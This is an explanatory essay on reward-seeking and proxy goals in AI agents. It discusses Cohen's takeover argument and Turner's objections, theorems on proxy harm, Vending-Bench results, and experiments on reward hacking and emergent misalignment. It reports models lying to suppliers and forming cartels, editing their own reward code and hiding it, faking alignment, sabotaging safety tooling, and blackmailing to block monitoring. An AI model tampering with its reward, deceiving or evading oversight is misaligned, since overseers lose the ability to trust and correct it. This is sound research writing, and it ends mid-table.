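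Much of the argument depends on the agent's initial bias, and Cohen thinks the premise about this bias is false for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a simple hypothesis. The alternative is that a computer on Earth simulates the game and gives out reward when it registers a win. A program that knows only chess would need a much more complex model to represent this, and it could hardly test the idea through chess moves. In the comparison above, p is then so close to zero that the test is not worth running. An agent that works with computers and cameras has to understand them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

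One of the interviewers suggested training the agent to reject the camera hypothesis by holding up numbers on sheets of paper and pressing a button to indicate that they are not the real reward. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button, which fits all the evidence. Still, each exception complicates the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis. Cohen thought it worth studying whether enough exceptions would make an agent ignore the camera hypothesis.

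The premise about cost depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A *myopic* agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, has little time to benefit from an experiment. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to increase its reward over the next hour. But the agent might break the clock that ends the hour, so the developers would need to consider how long breaking it would take.

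A designer could also make the premise about power false. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator, who asks it questions and rewards good answers. The agent can only display text, it maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens, and the session ends early if any information seems about to leak. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards. But nothing the operator did after leaving could increase those rewards, so the agent would have no reason to plan for the outside world. The drawback is that the agent can be useful only through what the operator understands.

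An agent would plausibly win a contest with people if it were far more capable than they are, but the interviewers doubted that it would face only people, because other AI systems might oppose it. Cohen answered that if these systems also tried to control their rewards, the strongest could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the other systems also satisfy the earlier premises. A chess program or a pessimistic agent might not, so it might not accept the offer.

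The interviewers also asked why the agent would protect a camera when it could write a 1 into the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agreed that it might well do that. But people would notice that the agent had stopped working and would shut it down, so it would still need to defend the computer, much as it would need to defend the camera.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a principle for building agents that have no incentive to rewrite the function that computes their reward. The agent evaluates every possible future with its current reward function, so changing the function to give a 1 for everything would not make a future score any higher. However, if the current function scores whatever the camera sees, the agent still has an incentive to cover the camera with the sheet of paper.

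### Turner's objection

The argument assumes an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training tends to produce such an agent. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner's everyday example is a choice between getting pizza without the reward of eating it and getting that reward without the pizza.

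As with the robot that puts rubbish in a bin, reward shapes the agent's habits of thought even if the agent doesn't want reward. For example, someone who went for pizza because it would be rewarding would become a little more inclined to seek reward, but someone who went to be with friends would not.

Turner responds to the objection that some early agents will happen to connect their actions with reward, and that training will then strengthen the connection. A robot that learns to pick up rubbish in a blue room might equally connect picking up rubbish with blue walls. Nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls, so Turner argues that those who expect it to become obsessed with reward need to explain the difference.

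Some reinforcement learning methods have been mathematically proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these proofs have little bearing on real agents, because they rely on an algorithm that spreads information about a large reward back to every situation from which the agent could reach it. If people learned that way, everyone would be drawn towards a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Real agents do not try everything, and one that did would quickly destroy itself. If a robot never presses its reward button, it never gets a reward that would strengthen that action.

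Turner also thinks that an intelligent agent would deliberately avoid pressing the button. A robot that cares about clearing away rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and so to clear away less rubbish. This is a good reason for the robot not to reward itself, but it might still want control of the button to prevent anyone from changing its values, as Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote to the essay. The robot would then be interfering with the reward process even though it did not want reward at all.

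### Answers to Turner

Turner makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that calculates which actions will bring the most reward, and agrees that it would kill people and then wirehead. The agent in Cohen's argument is more like AIXI than like the rubbish robot, since it receives rewards as observations, builds hypotheses about them and plans to get more. Turner's argument is mainly about networks that training adjusts according to reward. These networks don't have to observe the reward, so Turner and Cohen could both be right about different agents.

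But Cohen thinks the argument also applies to trained networks once they are capable enough. An agent that faces new games must take something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. Since observations come through physical equipment, the agent can interfere with them. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

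This is a good answer to the claim that trained agents will have only habits, but it does not show that they will pursue the stored number. In Cohen's own example, a chatbot learns that it is doing well when the user writes something like "perfect, that's great". The chatbot might set out to produce those words by any means, or it might treat them as a sign that it has helped and have no interest in forged praise. Similarly, an employee can treat a manager's comments as evidence of what the job requires without wanting to forge them.

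Cohen would say that the helpful chatbot has a strong bias towards the box hypothesis, while Turner would say that it wants to help. Cohen regards this as largely a difference of language, since saying that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning is the same as saying that it wants to win. On this view, they disagree about which biases training gives to capable agents. Cohen thinks that a bias towards the real task would have to be enormous, but Turner sees no reason to expect an agent to single out reward from everything else that accompanied success.

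Turner points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have this as their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test behaviour only in the real world. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, which a man who wanted to pass on his genes would find very useful. A training program with a model of the world could invent such situations and train the agent on them before they arose. Many programs do not do this, so the reply applies more to the training methods Cohen expects than to those Turner was discussing.

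*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives the wider argument that training selects for reward-seeking, because trying to get reward may be the best way for a capable agent that understands its situation to get it. It also lists objections, including that training is finite and may contain few situations in which reward-seeking makes a difference.

In the 2022 essay, Turner assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it learned that reward existed. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. For this reason, Turner considers reward optimisation more likely in the 2025 essay, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Turner argues that what people call reward hacking in language models is almost always something other than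 reward optimisation. For example, a model may write the expected answers to a program's tests into its code, which is an unintended solution but does not interfere with the reward process.

A reader of that essay suggested that the goal of OpenAI's model o3 may lie somewhere between what the user wants and the reward. On this view, o3's goal seems to be to "solve the task" in a sense that can include tampering with tests, but the model would probably not short-circuit its reward if it could. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which goal a model has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues have since developed a test that gives a model different beliefs about what earns reward (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

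### After the rewards stop

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) distinguishes learning from feedback, which ends when training does, from choosing actions to achieve a goal, which continues after deployment. An agent can therefore keep seeking reward after people stop computing it.

Mallen and Shlegeris think the agent's behaviour in deployment would be ambiguous unless developers continue to train it there. Their best guess is that it would act as if it were still in training. Suppose the agent believes there is a 1% chance that someone is scoring its current task. Good work earns 0.8 and bad work earns 0.2 if the task is scored, and both earn nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.008 for good work and 0.002 for bad work, so the agent should do good work. The same is true for any probability above zero.

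This reasoning holds only if the agent has no other way to get reward. Suppose it also sees a 5% chance of restarting the training program and setting its own reward to 1. The expected reward from trying is about 0.05, several times what it expects from good work. An agent that learned to seek a high number in the program's reward variable would gain a great deal from this, but one that learned to seek a high score from the original grader on the current task would gain nothing.

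Kokotajlo draws a related distinction between an agent that tries to get reinforced and one that tries to do whatever the training process would have reinforced if it were still running. The second agent has a clear aim in deployment and no reason to edit the grader's code, because editing it wouldn't change how the original process would have judged its actions. But it would still repeat the grader's mistakes. If the clerk who graded the mail model had rewarded it for adding "invoice" to the subject lines of newsletters, the model would keep doing so after the clerk left.

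Developers could try to identify a reward-seeker by credibly offering the agent high reward for something harmful or useless, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. But the test could miss other agents that behave much like reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. For example, an agent might aim to keep its present motivations in control of its behaviour after deployment. It would pursue reward in ordinary training, because reward preserves those motivations, but it would refuse the offer because accepting would expose it.

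### Distracted by a score counter

Training could also teach an agent to value numbers that merely look like reward. Kokotajlo imagines this happening to Agent-3, a fictional AI system in the *AI 2027* scenario. In this version, its reinforcement learning starts with thousands of computer games, which are an easy source of varied and difficult tasks. Later, it learns to write code and reply to messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. Many of the games display a score, and the agent gets into the habit of raising it. If someone then adds a shiny score counter to its Slack workspace, the counter distracts it somewhat from its work. For instance, if the counter went up with each message, the agent might send more messages than the work required.

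Kokotajlo says the agent might do this even if it knew that the counter had nothing to do with reinforcement. A reward-seeker with the same knowledge would ignore the counter, and so would an agent that cared only about its work. The distracted agent is pursuing a proxy. Raising the visible score reliably earned reward in the games, and training never required the agent to distinguish scores that affected reward from other scores.

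Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests agent did something similar when it tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. That agent was far simpler than Agent-3 and may not have been able to tell a displayed key from a real one, whereas Agent-3 would understand the difference. Kokotajlo notes that the learning method's inductive bias may work against such proxies, and that the intended goal would also have earned high reward in training, so the agent might have learned that goal instead.

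Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of an AI like Agent-3. An agent can have several goals, so the estimates can add up to more than 100%. Kokotajlo gave 50% to reward and 50% to a category that combines proxies with generally useful goals such as gaining resources. One colleague gave 5% to reward and 80% to the combined category, and the other gave 20% and 50%. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

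The effect of a score counter would be easy to study. Developers could add counters to some of an agent's tasks, truthfully tell it that the counters had no effect on anything, and see whether its work changed. If it did, they could include meaningless counters in training, just as moving the coin in a few levels taught the CoinRun agent not to treat the end of the level as its goal.

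## A business agent that maximises quarterly revenue

A company's revenue is the money it earns from sales in a given period. Revenue usually rises when the company is doing well, and it is far easier to measure than the company's long-run value to its owners. That makes revenue a plausible proxy for an AI agent to learn.

Suppose a company wants an agent to maximise the long-run value of its business and trains it on simulated quarters. In each quarter, the agent sets prices and decides what to make. The simulator then simulates the next ten years of the business, and the agent's reward is the resulting value. The simulated customers never stock up, so a discount cannot persuade them to order early. The accounting software records a sale only when the goods leave the warehouse, and the agent cannot change the entries. In every training quarter, the decision that maximises long-run value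 also maximises that quarter's revenue.

### Three ways to finish a quarter

After training, the agent takes over the real business, where customers do stock up and the agent keeps the accounts. Near the end of a quarter, it can sell as usual, offer discounts to bring orders forward, or record orders as sales before the goods ship. In these invented figures, selling as usual scores 100 on every measure.

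| Option | Recorded revenue | Actual revenue | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Discounts that pull orders forward | 130 | 130 | 80 |
| Booking unshipped orders | 150 | 95 | 40 |

The discounts bring in real money, but many of the orders would have come next quarter at full price, and customers learn to wait for the next discount. Booking unshipped orders makes the accounts look best. It slightly reduces actual revenue, because staff spend time on paperwork instead of selling, and it badly damages the company once auditors find the false entries.

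An agent that pursues long-run value will keep selling as usual. An agent that pursues actual revenue will offer the discounts, and one that pursues the revenue figure in the accounts will book the unshipped orders. In training, all three would have made the same decisions and earned the same reward.

The figure in the accounts is a stored number, like the thermostat's log file, but it doesn't record the reward, which came from the simulator's estimate of long-run value. An agent that sought reward, and acted as if training were still going on, would therefore keep selling as usual. The three options can expose an agent that pursues revenue, but they can't distinguish a reward-seeker from the agent the designers wanted.

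The quarterly time frame also matters. Suppose ordinary sales bring in 100 a quarter, and the discounts sell 40 worth of next quarter's orders early for 30. Revenue is then 130 this quarter and 60 the next, for a total of 190 instead of 200. An agent that had learned to maximise revenue over two quarters would reject the discounts. Training did not favour either goal over the other, because the simulated customers never moved orders between quarters.

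### Rewarding revenue and rewarding value

A company could end up with a revenue-seeking agent in two ways. It may have rewarded revenue in training, perhaps because nobody trusted a ten-year forecast. The reward was then wrong, and an agent that offers discounts is doing what it was rewarded for. Or the company may have rewarded long-run value, as in the scenario, but never trained the agent on a quarter in which the best decision for long-run value differed from the best decision for revenue. In that case, the agent has misgeneralised from a correct reward.

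Adding training quarters in which customers stock up has opposite effects in the two cases. In this example, the agent starts by choosing ordinary sales half the time and discounts the other half.

| What the company rewards | Ordinary sales | Discounts | Average | Advantage of discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue | 100 | 130 | 115 | +15 |
| Long-run value | 100 | 80 | 90 | −10 |

Training on the new quarters teaches the agent to stop discounting if the company rewards value, but to discount more if it rewards revenue. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent only because the reward for touching the coin was already correct.

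The two cases are hard to tell apart if the company rewards revenue but trains only on quarters in which the decisions that raise revenue also raise value. The designers would then approve of every decision that earned a high score, even though their scoring rule was wrong. The agent might even learn to pursue value. The wrong rule would matter only when the company added quarters in which some decisions raised revenue but not value.

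### When a proxy leaves something out

An agent that pursues revenue might do slightly worse than one that pursues value, or it might ruin the company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which there is no limit to the eventual harm. Their model is about what an agent maximises, not how it came to do so, so it applies whether the agent's designers rewarded revenue or the agent misgeneralised. It makes these assumptions:

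1. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about.
2. True utility goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.
3. Resources are limited, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum.
4. The agent's proxy goes up with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can be.

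Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would therefore not yet be as high as it could be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality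 in the proxy. The table shows one possible course of events, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises with the proxy. After the middle stage, the system takes more from diversity and well-being than it adds elsewhere, and true utility ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

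In this table, attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Their second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further, and it depends on a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that among the states that reach a given level of utility with the available resources, no attribute can rise or fall without limit. If the condition holds at every level of utility, however low, and an attribute can fall far enough, maximising a proxy that omits it will eventually push utility down to any level, whatever method the agent uses.

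Compactness holds, under some further technical assumptions, if increasing any attribute adds less value, relative to its cost, the more of it there already is. The first gains in revenue may then be well worth a small loss of product quality, but later gains are not worth the quality lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement, but it is hard to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. Between revisions, small changes by the agent will improve the outcome if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the agent doesn't waste resources. For example, revenue might be a good target for a company that is about to run out of cash, but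 a bad one a year later.

### How much harm a proxy does

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper from 2026, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong test of whether a proxy does harm. Neth imagines a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and resources impose the limit

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

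The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty, for a utility of 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the agent will do harm.

Neth also thinks compactness rules out too much. It cannot hold if there is a limit to how low utility can go, but a proxy can still do harm in that case.

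Neth's alternative condition, actual balance, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. When it holds, the first theorem implies that maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The world that starts with 3 of each feature meets this condition, but the one that starts with 2 of each does not. Most companies probably meet it, since their customers trust them to some extent and no achievable revenue would make up for losing all that trust. A stall selling souvenirs to tourists who never come back might be an exception.

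Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the best achievable utility minus the utility from maximising the proxy. In the revenue scenario, the loss is 100 − 80 = 20 if the agent maximises actual revenue and 100 − 40 = 60 if it maximises the figure in the accounts. The company should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 20 units of utility to replace actual revenue with long-run value as the agent's objective.

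These results describe the eventual outcome of maximising a proxy, but not how soon it occurs. Neth accepts that a proxy can do good in the short run and suggests that people stop maximising it when things start to get worse. That requires someone to notice the decline, but in the scenario the most damaging option produces the best accounts, and the discounts look like a success until the next quarter.

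A proxy can also take account of everything people value and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has passed a strict test before deployment. People give each state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and the agent may disagree with them about only a small fraction of the states. The paper's example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

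| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that unless people regard some state as perfect, an agent that will bring about the worst state can pass a test that allows even one disagreement. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a wrong value for a single setting would be enough to produce such an agent. Cross and colleagues also extend the analysis to proxies that depend on every attribute, which Neth had noted were missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

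The result shows that such an agent could pass the test, but it doesn't give the probability that training would produce one. The disagreement has to concern a terrible state that the agent values above all others. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises, such as a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 plans by recorded revenue and the top one is fraudulent. A maximiser will always choose the fraudulent plan. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, but will also usually pass over the best honest plan.

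### Treating a means as an end

Owners mostly want revenue for what it leads to, so an agent that pursues it for its own sake has confused a means with an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, which could be stages in the work of a sales agent:

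- *Looking for a customer* has a reward of 0. Each day, the agent has a 1% chance of finding one.
- *Negotiating* has a reward of −1, because it costs money. The next day, the agent can either close the deal or go on negotiating.
- *Closing the deal* has a reward of 20. The agent then goes back to looking for a customer.

An agent that closes every deal promptly spends an average of 100 days looking, one day negotiating and one day closing. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

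Now suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 1 for each day of negotiating, because negotiations lead to sales. By this measure, an agent that closes deals promptly earns 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, and an agent that never stops negotiating earns 1 a day. Training for the highest average reward therefore favours endless negotiation, which actually loses 1 a day, the worst possible result. Even a reward of 0.2 for negotiating, a hundredth of the reward for a sale, would have this effect.

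The situation is so sensitive because the agent cannot often return to the state that people really want, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is useful only as a step toward another. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but they expect the same problem in more complex settings with these two features. They imagine a therapy program for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets patients to resist their compulsions for a minute at a time and never moves on to longer periods. A cured patient would stop using the program, which would then earn no more reward.

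Designers can make this mistake by hand, but Marklund and colleagues show how it can also come from human feedback. In a common method, people compare short stretches of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. People may prefer a stretch that ends in a negotiation because they expect a sale to follow, but the algorithm treats their choice as evidence that negotiating is good in itself. If people choose this way and compare enough pairs of single steps, the inferred reward will measure how much future reward can be expected from each state. Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top and stayed there.

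In all these cases the reward is wrong. But the keys-and-chests agent also came to value an intermediate step, collecting keys, even though it had been rewarded only for opening chests. Removing every reward for intermediate steps therefore does not guarantee that an agent will not come to value them.

### Training models on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to succeed commercially. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic goods, based on product descriptions from Amazon. A third model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them.

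El and Zou compared two training methods. The first trained the model to write pitches like those most customers had chosen, and the second also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They tested the models on products that weren't in the training data and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
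|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, chosen pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, chosen pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, chosen pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation increased in every row, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, but a trained model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material". People, like the simulated customers, also favoured the trained model's pitches. They preferred the pitch from the Llama trained on comments to the one from the untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

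The paper's headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, is about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. Under one method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from roughly 9 to 15 in 1,024, while its sales barely improved. This does not fit well with the idea that selling more required more deception.

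El and Zou ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by 22% to 27%. In social media posts, it rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53% for Llama.

This is evidence about the effects of a wrong reward. The customers had no way to check claims, so a false claim that helped sell the product earned the model the same approval as a true one. It is less clear whether the models learned to pursue sales or only picked up a habit of adding attractive details. One could test this by telling a trained model that customers will check every claim against the product description. A model pursuing sales should then make fewer false claims, while a habit would probably persist.

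### Telling models to make money

Other experiments instruct a model to meet a commercial target. The model may pursue profit simply because someone told it to, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about what training has taught it to pursue.

The best-known series of tests began with *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. Even the better models sometimes forgot orders or misread delivery schedules and never recovered. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. A model starts with $500 and has a year to buy stock, negotiate with suppliers by email and set prices. The company tells the model that its main goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that only the balance at the end of the year will count.

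In September 2026, Andon Labs published a comparison of recent models, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Some of the conduct in the table comes from the Arena version of Vending-Bench, in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
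| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

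GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so success in this simulation does not require dishonesty. All the models had the same instruction, so at least part of the reason some lied and others didn't must lie in the models themselves, including how their developers trained them. But lying does not show that a model has learned to value profit. It may interpret instructions very literally, or it may treat deception as acceptable when the supplier seems imaginary.

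Some models also tried to gain power over their rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But models did not always keep their agreements. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

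A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only 12th on the benchmark in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the model knew it was in a test and recalled details from a paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap, and it mistook a customer's complaint for a test question. It also placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. Its behaviour may reveal little about how it would run a business it believed was real.

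Andon Labs has since tried real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money.

| Model | Total sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
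|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing ranked first, largely because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model, because 77 hours is too short for most spending on a new business to pay off. The short window does limited harm while developers use profit only to instruct and rank models. If they used the same 77-hour score as a training reward, they would teach their models to do as little as possible.

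## Language models that went from gaming tasks to tampering with reward

A model that earns reward by cheating on a task may learn only that cheat, or it may learn something broader that shows up in situations where it was never rewarded for cheating. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by training language models on small cheats and then observing them in other situations. A model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw in order to study it is called a *model organism*.

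There are at least three possible explanations for cheating that spreads. The model may have picked up tricks that it uses out of habit wherever they fit. It may have started reward-seeking, or choosing actions based on what it believes the grader will reward. Or it may have learned to act as a certain kind of character, or *persona*. Language models learn from text to imitate many kinds of people, so training one to cheat might also bring out other traits that it associates with cheaters.

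| Explanation | New task with an unfamiliar loophole | Conversation with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Habits | Tries familiar tricks | Behaves as before |
| Reward-seeking | Looks for the loophole | Behaves as before, unless it thinks someone is scoring it |
| "Cheater" persona | Probably cheats | May lie, threaten or help with crimes |

### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built a sequence of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. At first, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. Later, it could do so by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The last task gave the model access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The researchers used this task only for testing, not training.

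After training on the rest of the sequence, the model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of the 45, it also altered the tests that could have revealed the change. A control model trained to be helpful, but not on the sequence, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is not due to chance.

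Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks. This reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and training the model to be harmless did not eliminate it either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, counts the result as weak positive evidence, because the rate was low and ordinary training may never include such a sequence of tasks.

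If the model strongly wanted reward and understood the code in front of it, it should have tampered far more often than once every 730 attempts, unless it expected punishment. Habit could explain much of the tampering, since altering a checklist and altering reward code both involve editing a file that determines the score. Habit less easily explains why the model hid what it had done, but seven cases are too few to settle the question.

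### Learning to cheat from written examples

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 conversations in which an assistant games a stated measure of success on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. If the assistant is told that a grader will count certain words, it might fill its answer with them. The researchers then trained several models to imitate the assistant.

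After training on conversations that included cheating, the models gamed tasks they had not seen before. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and if they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave high rewards regardless of the quality of the work. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on similar conversations without the cheating did not have this effect.

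Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it earlier in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 65% when the wording suggested a coding task.

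The models probably prefer ignorant graders because they learned to write like an assistant that cares about scores. They were trained by imitation and no grader scored their attempts, so they can't have been rewarded for seeking reward. The preference still looks like reward-seeking, because filling an answer with keywords doesn't teach a model anything about choosing a grader. Imitating such a persona would also explain why the models talked about dictatorship when there was no score to improve.

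The wider misalignment did not appear in every model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three newer models on the same conversations and asked them general questions, with prompts that described the cheating. The share of misaligned answers rose from 12.0% to 30.4% for Qwen3.6-27B but barely changed for Gemma-4-31B, and OLMo-3.1-32B gave no misaligned answers before or after. All three models had learned to game the measures in their tasks, so a model can learn to do this without becoming misaligned more generally.

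### Learning to cheat in Anthropic's coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's real training programme, choosing tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating. The model rarely discovered the cheats by itself, so in some runs they put hints in the prompt. In others they taught it the cheats through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which changes a model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that present the new beliefs as fact.

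After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to its coding tasks. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with fictional criminals, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

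Some of this behaviour could be reward-seeking. The safety code was for a tool that detects reward hacking, and a model that earns reward by cheating could keep doing so if the tool did not work. But helping criminals would not earn the model any reward, which suggests that this behaviour came from a persona.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misalignment in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

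Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the company's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried a version with public models and coding problems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the prompt described three cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway.

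The table shows how often Olmo misbehaved in three of the tests. In the monitoring test, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the colleague test, it could invent evidence against a human trader so the firm would expand the AI's role.

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | General questions | Monitoring test | Colleague test |
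|---|---|---|---|---|
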